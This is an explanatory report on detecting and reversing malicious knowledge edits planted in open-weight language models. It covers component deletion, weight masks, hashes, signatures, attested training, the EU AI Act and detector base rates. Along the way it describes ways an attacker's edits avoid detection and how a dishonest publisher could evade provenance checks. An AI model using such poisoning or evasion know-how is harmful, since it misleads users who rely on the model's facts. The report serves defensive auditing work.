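The best recovery at any k up to 15 was 94% on GPT-2 XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% on Qwen2.5. The differences roughly follow how concentrated the edit is. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component is almost identical to the ROME update, so deleting it is usually enough. In GPT-J, the second component also resembles the update (cosine similarity 0.45), and deleting both raised recovery from 32% to 73%. In Llama 3, the edit is spread over several components, and recovery rose gradually as more of them were deleted.

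They also measured the KL divergence between the original and treated models, which is zero when the two models' next-token probabilities are identical. On prompts about the edited facts, deleting fifteen components reduced the average divergence from 6.0 to 0.009 on GPT-2 XL, from 11.6 to 0.22 on GPT-J, from 10.1 to 0.60 on Llama 3, and from 9.0 to 1.5 on Qwen2.5. Results on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 varied widely between prompts, so their averages probably combine many near-perfect reversals with some failures.

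To check for wider damage, Youssef and colleagues deleted fifteen components from edited Llama 3 models and ran them on six standard tests, including grammar, sentiment and general knowledge. The models scored about as well as before the deletion, and their scores varied less. Youssef and colleagues conclude that reversal does no harm. They did not include the original model in the comparison, although this matters little if a single edit barely changes such scores. A bigger problem is that these tests could miss damage to individual facts for the same reason that they miss edits.

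### Removing the false answer without restoring the true one

With fifteen components deleted, GPT-J gave the planted answer only 2% of the time, but it gave the original answer only 79% of the time and some other answer in the remaining cases. Llama 3 also gave a new wrong answer in one case. It originally gave Canada as the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship, an edit changed this to Belgium, and reversal changed it to the United States. If the edit had concerned the maximum dose of a drug, reversal could have replaced the attacker's wrong number with an arbitrary wrong number, leaving the patient no safer even though the attacker no longer controlled the error.

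Some of the failures are harmless. After reversal, GPT-2 XL called David Beckham a "footballer" instead of a "soccer player", which doesn't count as recovery because the words differ.

However, the scoring can also be too generous, because it compares only the next token, which is often a word like "the". When asked to complete "Concha Espina passed away at", the original Llama 3 continued with "the age of 70", while a copy that had been edited with AlphaEdit and then treated continued with "the age of 88". This counts as a success because the first token matches. The published recovery rates therefore measure how often the treated model starts its answer with the same token as the original, and the share of facts it fully recovers could be noticeably lower.

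Even a perfect reversal only restores what the original model would have said, including its mistakes. Llama 3 originally described Charles Nungesser, a French pilot, as a native of the United States. An edit changed the answer to Mumbai, and the treatment restored the original, incorrect answer.

### Edits outside the strongest components

Other editing methods change several matrices, and Youssef and colleagues treated all of them at once. The table gives the best result for each combination. The third column shows how many of each matrix's components they deleted, out of the total.

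| Method and model | Facts edited | Components deleted | Original answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 1 of 1,600 | 74% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 1 | 54 of 4,096 | 75% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 33 of 3,584 | 55% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 475 of 1,600 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 1 | 2,162 of 4,096 | 64% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 1,000 | 490 of 4,096 | 67% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000 | 1,065 of 3,584 | 47% |
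| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1,000 | 550 of 1,600 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 1,065 of 4,096 | 63% |

Recovery was similar when they made the 1,000 edits in ten successive batches.

MEMIT edits are harder to reverse in large batches than one at a time, but batch size hardly affects how hard AlphaEdit edits are to reverse. Youssef and colleagues attribute the large number of deletions for AlphaEdit to its restricted directions, which keep the edit out of the strongest components.

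On Llama 3, the best result for a single AlphaEdit edit required deleting more than half of the components in each of five matrices. This may work more by nearly switching off the MLP in five layers than by isolating the edit. The rest of the model would then supply the original answer. Deleting the same number of components from the unedited model and counting how many of its answers change would help distinguish these explanations. The capability tests covered only ROME edits with fifteen components deleted, so they don't measure what else a model loses when more than two thousand are deleted.

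### Choosing how many components to delete

Youssef and colleagues found the best k by trying many values and comparing the answers with those of the original model. An auditor without that model can't do this.

For ROME edits, the exact value of k hardly matters as long as it is large enough. Deleting fifteen components was within 1.3 percentage points of the best result on all four models. The same rule would fail badly on other methods. Fifteen would be far too few for AlphaEdit. After a MEND edit to GPT-J, deleting one component recovered 71% of the original answers, while deleting two recovered 11% and deleting three recovered 47%.

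The number of edits doesn't determine k either. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the best result for 1,000 edits took about half as many deletions as the best result for one edit, with almost the same recovery. Probably a wide range of values works about equally well there, and small fluctuations determine which one scores best.

An auditor could estimate k by planting test edits in the suspect model. The auditor would record the model's answer to a harmless question, plant a different answer, and increase k until the recorded answer returned. Repeating this with a few dozen questions would show which k usually works for that matrix. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure, and it assumes the auditor uses the same editing method as the attacker. If the auditor plants test edits with ROME and the attacker used AlphaEdit, the chosen k will leave the real edit in place.

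An auditor who doesn't know the planted answer also has no clear way to tell whether the treatment has removed it. The auditor can compare the model's answers before and after treatment, but some of the differences will be new errors.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues tested whether deleting the same individual weights could reverse many different edits. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the edited matrix, where each zero deletes the weight at its position. They trained it to make the original object more likely than the planted one while deleting few weights and keeping the model's output close to the original's.

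For ROME, they trained each mask on 3,000 single edits and tested it on 1,700 others covering the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts in one batch, trained the mask on only one of the edited layers, and tested it on a different batch of 1,000. The table shows results on the unseen edits; lower perplexity is better. Before masking, the edited models almost never preferred the original object.

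| Method and model | Weights deleted from the matrix | Original object preferred | Top answer restored | Perplexity: original / edited / masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8 / 44.5 / 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5 / 9.6 / 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4 / 8.1 / 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8 / 17.9 / 19.0 |
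| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5 / 10.8 / 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4 / 7.7 / 7.7 |

Surprisingly, deleting the weights at one fixed set of positions can reverse edits about many different subjects. In GPT-2 XL, the average change at the deleted positions was only a tenth of the average over the whole matrix, so the mask doesn't simply delete the weights that changed most. The deletions were concentrated in a few of the matrix's outputs, and one output lost 75% of its weights.

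The mask worked less well on ten relations that weren't in its training data. For these, the original object ranked above the edited one 77% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama 3.2. The Llama result is weak, because chance would give about 50%.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact rather than overwrite it. They measured each layer's contribution to the answer and found that the edit makes the edited layer's signal much stronger, about 35 times the normal level in GPT-2 XL. Attention modules in later layers then pick up too much of this signal, while later MLP modules behave much as before. The mask removes most of the excess attention. When they applied it during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that most edits depend on this mechanism.

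Some of their other tests also suggest that the original answer survives. When they deleted whole rows or columns instead of individual weights, they reached 90% reversal only after removing nearly all of the edited matrix. The rest of the model must therefore contain enough information to favour the original object in most cases. Baser and colleagues found similar evidence without changing the weights. When they split the same question into tokens in unusual ways, 38.6% of these alternative tokenizations brought back the answer from before the edit or deletion.

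The survival of original answers helps auditors undo falsehoods, but it also means that personal data a developer tried to delete by editing may still be recoverable.

The mask is hard to use in practice because training it requires the original model and thousands of edits with known content. An auditor with the original model could restore the original weights instead. The mask might be more useful when the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because the auditor could train the mask on the public model and apply it to the fine-tuned version. The experiments didn't test this use or include AlphaEdit.

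### What treatment costs a clean model

An auditor who tries to remove edits from every suspicious model will also treat many unedited ones. No study has fully measured how much this damages them, but published results give a rough idea.

In Youssef and colleagues' output-instability test, unedited Llama 3 produced an average of 1.36 different five-token continuations per Wikipedia text as the number of deleted components varied from zero to fifteen. Every text has at least one continuation, so at least 64 of the 100 texts must have kept the same one throughout. This is reassuring for ordinary prose, but a change in even a few per cent of factual answers would matter more.

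Masking a clean copy of a model would probably raise its perplexity by about 6%. The best evidence comes from edits that hardly affected perplexity themselves. A ROME edit on Llama 3.2 raised it by about 1%, and masking then raised it by another 6%. For MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, masking also added about 6%.

These estimates cover one matrix. An auditor who doesn't know which layer to treat might have to treat all 32 in Llama 3 8B, and the damage could accumulate.

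If treatment turned only 1% of a model's correct answers into wrong ones, it would create 100 errors among 10,000 questions the model used to answer correctly, in order to remove one planted falsehood that might not exist. Treatment therefore seems a poor routine precaution, and is easier to justify when the auditor has strong evidence of an edit in a particular matrix.

A model may also contain edits that its users want to keep, such as corrections of outdated facts. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits in each model and found that deleting the strongest components removed the useful edits along with the rest. Their alternative shrinks individual entries within those components. It uses the model with the components deleted as a guide to the correct answers for selected questions, and it limits changes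 at tokens other than the end of the subject's name.

When Jiang and colleagues reversed 50 of 100 ROME edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact, 76% of the targeted answers matched the original model's, and the answers for 84% of the other edits stayed the same. With MEMIT, the figures were 59% and 55%. Editing the selected facts back disturbed the other edits less than their method did in every comparison on CounterFact, but their method usually did better on zsRE. The results therefore only partly support their claim that the method preserves the other edits better.

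Both approaches require the auditor to know the subject and relation of each edit they want to reverse. An auditor who can't read the edits has to remove all of them or none.

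## Checking origin and reaching a verdict

An auditor who can't read an edit may still be able to find out where the weights came from and what the publisher did to them. Verifiable evidence of this history is called the model's provenance. Disguises and noise can't interfere with gathering it, because the auditor doesn't have to interpret the weights. But the auditor does have to trust somebody, so each check below also has to be tested against a publisher who lies.

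### File hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. SHA-256, a common type, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a downloaded file has the hash that the original developer published, the auditor can treat it as identical to the developer's file.

This check would have exposed PoisonGPT if the user had gotten the hash from EleutherAI. A hash listed on the fake account's page would have matched the edited file. A match also doesn't rule out planted facts in the original developer's file.

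A hash mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because converting a model to another file format or splitting it into smaller files changes the hashes without changing any weights. After a mismatch, the auditor should compare the weights themselves.

### Publisher signatures

A digital signature ties a hash to an identity. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing program hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user's program checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. The manifest can include the tokenizer and configuration files,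 which helps because changes to them can alter a model's answers even when the weights are identical.

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key signed these exact files, but not that the key belongs to the developer the user has in mind. The standard accepts certificates that publishers issue to themselves, so the owner of the "EleuterAI" account could have given the edited model a valid signature. Signatures protect only users who know which identity to expect.

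CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, recommends that publishers sign several kinds of claims about a model, including its hash, the process and inputs that produced it, and properties such as benchmark scores. A signature proves who made a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. Even accurate signed benchmark scores could come from an edited model, since one edit barely changes them.

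CoSAI's remedy for a false signed claim is for users to trust the signer less. This should deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it will hardly deter someone who can open a new account. It also works only if somebody discovers that the claim is false, which may never happen with a single edited fact.

The guide exaggerates when it describes producers who sign their models as "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature could help a producer disown a copy that somebody else altered, but it would be evidence against a producer who planted the falsehood.

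Signatures are most useful against tampering after release. A hub that alters a signed model can't sign it again with the developer's key, so users who check for that key will notice. Checking the signature doesn't detect changes made before signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could change the model between the end of training and publication.

Anyone who steals a signing key can use it to sign malicious files. Sigstore, a signing service that the OpenSSF standard supports, reduces this risk with short-lived certificates. It also records signatures in a public log, where a developer can check whether anyone else has signed models in its name. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for signing and checking models this way.

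### How widely publishers sign models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically during upload. This automation makes signing much easier, but a signature added at upload can't reveal changes made before the upload.

Hugging Face instead lets users sign each commit, meaning each set of changes they upload. A valid signature earns the commit a "Verified" badge, according to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* states that a signed commit guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe, although a user could easily mistake the badge for a judgement about the model.

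*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face had no stated policy on signing, whereas Maven Central, the main registry for Java software, had required it since 2005. Hugging Face also didn't publish users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on its website to see which signatures were valid. Nobody appears to have published how many models on the platform had signatures in 2026.

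In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* listed commit signing and scans for malware and leaked passwords among the Hub's security features, but no check that a model was trained the way its publisher described.

### Attested training

A publisher can use secure hardware to provide evidence about the training itself. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* explains the principle, called attestation. A device contains a unique key that its manufacturer has certified. The device uses this key to sign statements about its own state, and a verifier checks them against a policy.

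AICert, the tool that Mithril Security developed after PoisonGPT, applies this to fine-tuning. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the following steps:

1. AICert starts a virtual machine at a cloud provider. A security module records hashes of the software as the machine starts.
2. AICert records hashes of the inputs, which include the training data and settings.
3. It runs Axolotl, a public fine-tuning program, and records the hashes of the resulting weights.
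4. The cloud provider's security module signs all the recorded hashes, and AICert turns them into a certificate.

The certificate proves that particular code ran on particular inputs and produced weights with a particular hash. If the publisher edited the model afterwards, its hash would no longer match. Someone who fine-tuned a news summarizer honestly and then planted a fact with ROME therefore couldn't use the certificate as evidence for the edited version.

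A lying publisher would have to plant the falsehood earlier, either by starting from a base model that already contains the edit or by putting false statements in the training data. The auditor can catch an edited base model by comparing its hash in the certificate with the developer's own. Mithril Security warns that users must check the code and data themselves, and a hash doesn't help with that unless the publisher also releases the data. Even then, the auditor may have to find a few false articles among millions. Attestation can therefore rule out a secret edit after training, but the auditor then has to search the data instead of the weights.

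The auditor must also trust the cloud provider and AICert's software. Outsiders can inspect the software because it is open source, but they can't inspect the provider's machines in the same way. Millet described version 1.0 in 2024 as a proof of concept for fine-tuning, with support for full training still to come. There is little sign that publishers of popular models used AICert in 2026.

### Repeating the training

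Without secure hardware, an auditor could ask for the data and code, run the training again and compare the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* objects that weights are generally not reproducible. The institute isn't a neutral source, since it supported AICert's development, but the objection is correct. Processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and the order affects rounding. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 when calculated left to right, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. Many such small differences can lead two honest runs to noticeably different weights.

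Huynh and Hardouin conclude that publishing the whole training process doesn't solve the problem of provenance. That is true if the auditor needs an exact match, but repeating the training approximately could still help isolate an edit.

In the toy example from the section on fine-tuning, training changed the matrix's two rows by (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.1), and the edit added (0.4, 1.6) to the first row. Suppose an auditor repeats the training and gets changes of (0.12, −0.17) and (0.28, 0.11). Subtracting the repeated model from the suspect leaves (0.38, 1.57) and (0.02, −0.01), which is almost the edit alone. The auditor could then try to match this difference to a subject.

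Nobody seems to have tested this on a real edited model. It would fail if honest runs differed from each other by much more than the size of the edit, which is more likely with longer training. The auditor would also need the publisher's data, and repeating a large model's original training would cost far too much.

Intermediate checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, make the task easier. The auditor can repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results before the differences grow much. If the publisher saved 50 checkpoints and made the edit between two of them, repeating five randomly chosen stretches would give only a 10% chance of including the right one. The auditor would do better to look first for a stretch in which one matrix changed unusually much. The auditor must also confirm that the final checkpoint is identical to the published model,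 because the publisher could have edited the model after saving it.

Cryptographers are working on proofs that a training run followed a stated procedure. Anyone could check these proofs without seeing the private data, and they could eventually remove the need to trust a cloud provider. So far, researchers have mostly used them to run a finished model or train an adapter, with models much smaller than the largest in use. Like AICert's certificates, they can't show that the training data is true.

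### Three proposals for model hubs

Youssef and colleagues make three proposals for keeping malicious edits out of shared models. The most useful is for the hub or an outside organisation to verify that a published model results from the training its publisher claims. This would stop a dishonest publisher from adding an edit after honest fine-tuning, but not from supplying false training data. The main obstacle is that the hub would need either attested training or enough data and computing power to repeat the training.

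Youssef and colleagues also suggest training models so that any edit ruins them unless the editor has a private key, which the original developer would keep or share with trusted organisations. This wouldn't stop a dishonest employee who had the key, and an attacker without the key could choose an older, unprotected model. People also often download open models to change them, and the protection would get in their way. If it allowed ordinary fine-tuning, an attacker could fine-tune the model on the false statement instead of editing it. The researchers admit that the idea may be hard to implement and don't present a working method.

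Their last proposal is a voluntary badge for publishers who declare which facts they edited and how. Hubs would list these publishers' models more prominently. The badge would take little effort to introduce and would help users distinguish honest corrections from unexplained changes. It offers almost no protection against a dishonest publisher, who could declare ten harmless corrections, leave out an eleventh edit and still get the badge and the extra visibility. An auditor who can isolate the edits could still use the declaration, because a weight difference of rank eleven would contradict a claim of ten edits.

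### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act is the legal provision closest to this problem. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, which is the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. That definition seems to cover a downloaded base model that somebody has edited.

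Article 16 places the duty on the system's provider, broadly the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. For example, the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a company that builds one on a downloaded model would have to consider whether somebody has tampered with that model. Article 15(5) doesn't require signatures, a comparison of weights or any other particular check.

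Article 15(5) is much less useful against someone who only uploads an edited model. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, which analyses the draft law, explains that the requirement applies to an AI system as a whole and that a model alone is not a system. Other parts of the Act regulate general-purpose models, but a news summarizer on a public hub is unlikely to fall under Article 15(5) unless somebody builds it into a high-risk system. The phrase "third parties" also fits badly when the provider planted the false fact. The duties for high-risk systems also did not yet apply in October 2026.

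### Why an alarm is not a verdict

Hubs and large organisations may want to screen many models automatically and examine only those that a detector flags. If edited models are rare, most of the flagged models will be unedited, even when the detector is good.

Suppose 2 of 1,000 models contain an edit. A detector finds 90% of edited models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average it will flag 1.8 edited models and 9.98 clean ones, so the share of flagged models that are really edited is

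1.8 / (1.8 + 9.98) = 15%

In general, if a fraction p of models are edited, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The next table uses the same detector and changes only how common edited models are.

| Edited models | Share of flagged models that are edited |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

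Nobody knows how common edited models are. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. These contained malware rather than edited facts, so the result is not an estimate of how common edits are. But if edited models were equally rare, the detector would find four or five of them and raise about 32,700 false alarms.

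Simpler scanners also raise false alarms. JFrog, a security company, describes a harmless test file on Hugging Face whose name labeled it benign and any detection a false positive. The platform's scanners marked it as unsafe.

A second test can make an alarm much more informative. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, a model that both tests flag has a 94% chance of being edited. Real tests are unlikely to have independent errors. A heavily fine-tuned model may look abnormal to every method that examines its weights, so the auditor should prefer a different kind of evidence, such as a specific false answer that clean relatives of the model don't give.

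An auditor who reports an alarm should give the detector's error rates and the assumed share of edited models, and describe the result as a reason to investigate. An accusation with only a 15% chance of being right could seriously harm a publisher.

### Verdict on a claimed exact copy

Suppose a publisher offers what it calls an exact copy of Llama 3 8B. If every hash matches Meta's, the auditor may write that the files are identical to Meta's release, but the match does not rule out a planted fact in that release.

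If the hashes differ, the auditor compares the weights with those of the same version of the original model, allowing for any change of file format. If even one matrix differs, the auditor may report that the model is not an exact copy and name the matrix. If the difference has rank one, the auditor may add that a ROME edit would produce such a difference.

This verdict doesn't depend on how common edited models are, because the auditor has observed the difference directly instead of inferring it from a statistical test. The auditor still doesn't know who made the change or why. The content of the change also remains unknown unless the auditor can read it from the weights and confirm it by comparing the two models' answers.

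### Verdict on a claimed adapter

If the publisher says the only change is a merged adapter, the consistency check from the section on fine-tuning shows whether the changed matrices and their ranks fit that description. If the publisher also supplies the adapter as a separate file, the auditor can merge it into the official model and check whether the result matches the published weights, apart from rounding.

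If the described adapter can't account for the change in a particular matrix, the auditor may say so and conclude that the publisher's description is false or incomplete. The mismatch doesn't show whether the publisher left something out deliberately.

If everything fits, the auditor can report that the changes are consistent with the claimed adapter and that no other weights differ, but not that the model contains no planted facts. The publisher could have trained the adapter on false statements, and it would still have the right rank and change the right matrices. To assess the adapter's content, the auditor would need to test the model's answers or inspect the training data.

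### Verdict on a claimed full fine-tune

The hardest case is when a publisher claims to have fine-tuned the whole model but supplies no intermediate checkpoints, attestation or data. The auditor can still check whether the claimed base model is plausible by comparing its weights, if they are public, with the suspect model's. *Stemma*, a method that looks for family relationships between models, offers further evidence, but its scores are statistical evidence rather than proof and shouldn't be the only basis for a judgement (*Stemma*, 2026).

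The auditor may then write that the weights are consistent with full fine-tuning of that base model. The report can also list which subjects and questions the auditor tested, which methods they used, and how many planted test edits those methods found. If the suspect model gives a false answer that several clean relatives don't, the auditor may report this as a fact about the model. The cause could still be an edit, an error in the training data or an accident of training.

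If the tests find nothing, the verdict on whether the model contains an edit is "undetermined", not "clean". Suppose 2 in 1,000 models of this kind contain an edit, and the auditor's tests find 60% of edits with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A negative result lowers the chance of an edit from 0.20% to about 0.08%, so the model is only somewhat more likely to be clean than it was before the audit.

Better detectors might improve on this, but theoretical results show that some planted behaviours can't be found efficiently, even with full access to the weights. These results assume that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe and that the attacker builds or trains the model in particular ways.

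The auditor can still recommend what to do when the verdict is undetermined. That verdict may be acceptable if the model will write summaries that people will check against the original articles. But a hospital that wants to use the model for drug doses has good reason to insist on checkpoints, training data or an attested run, and to choose another model if the publisher can't provide them.
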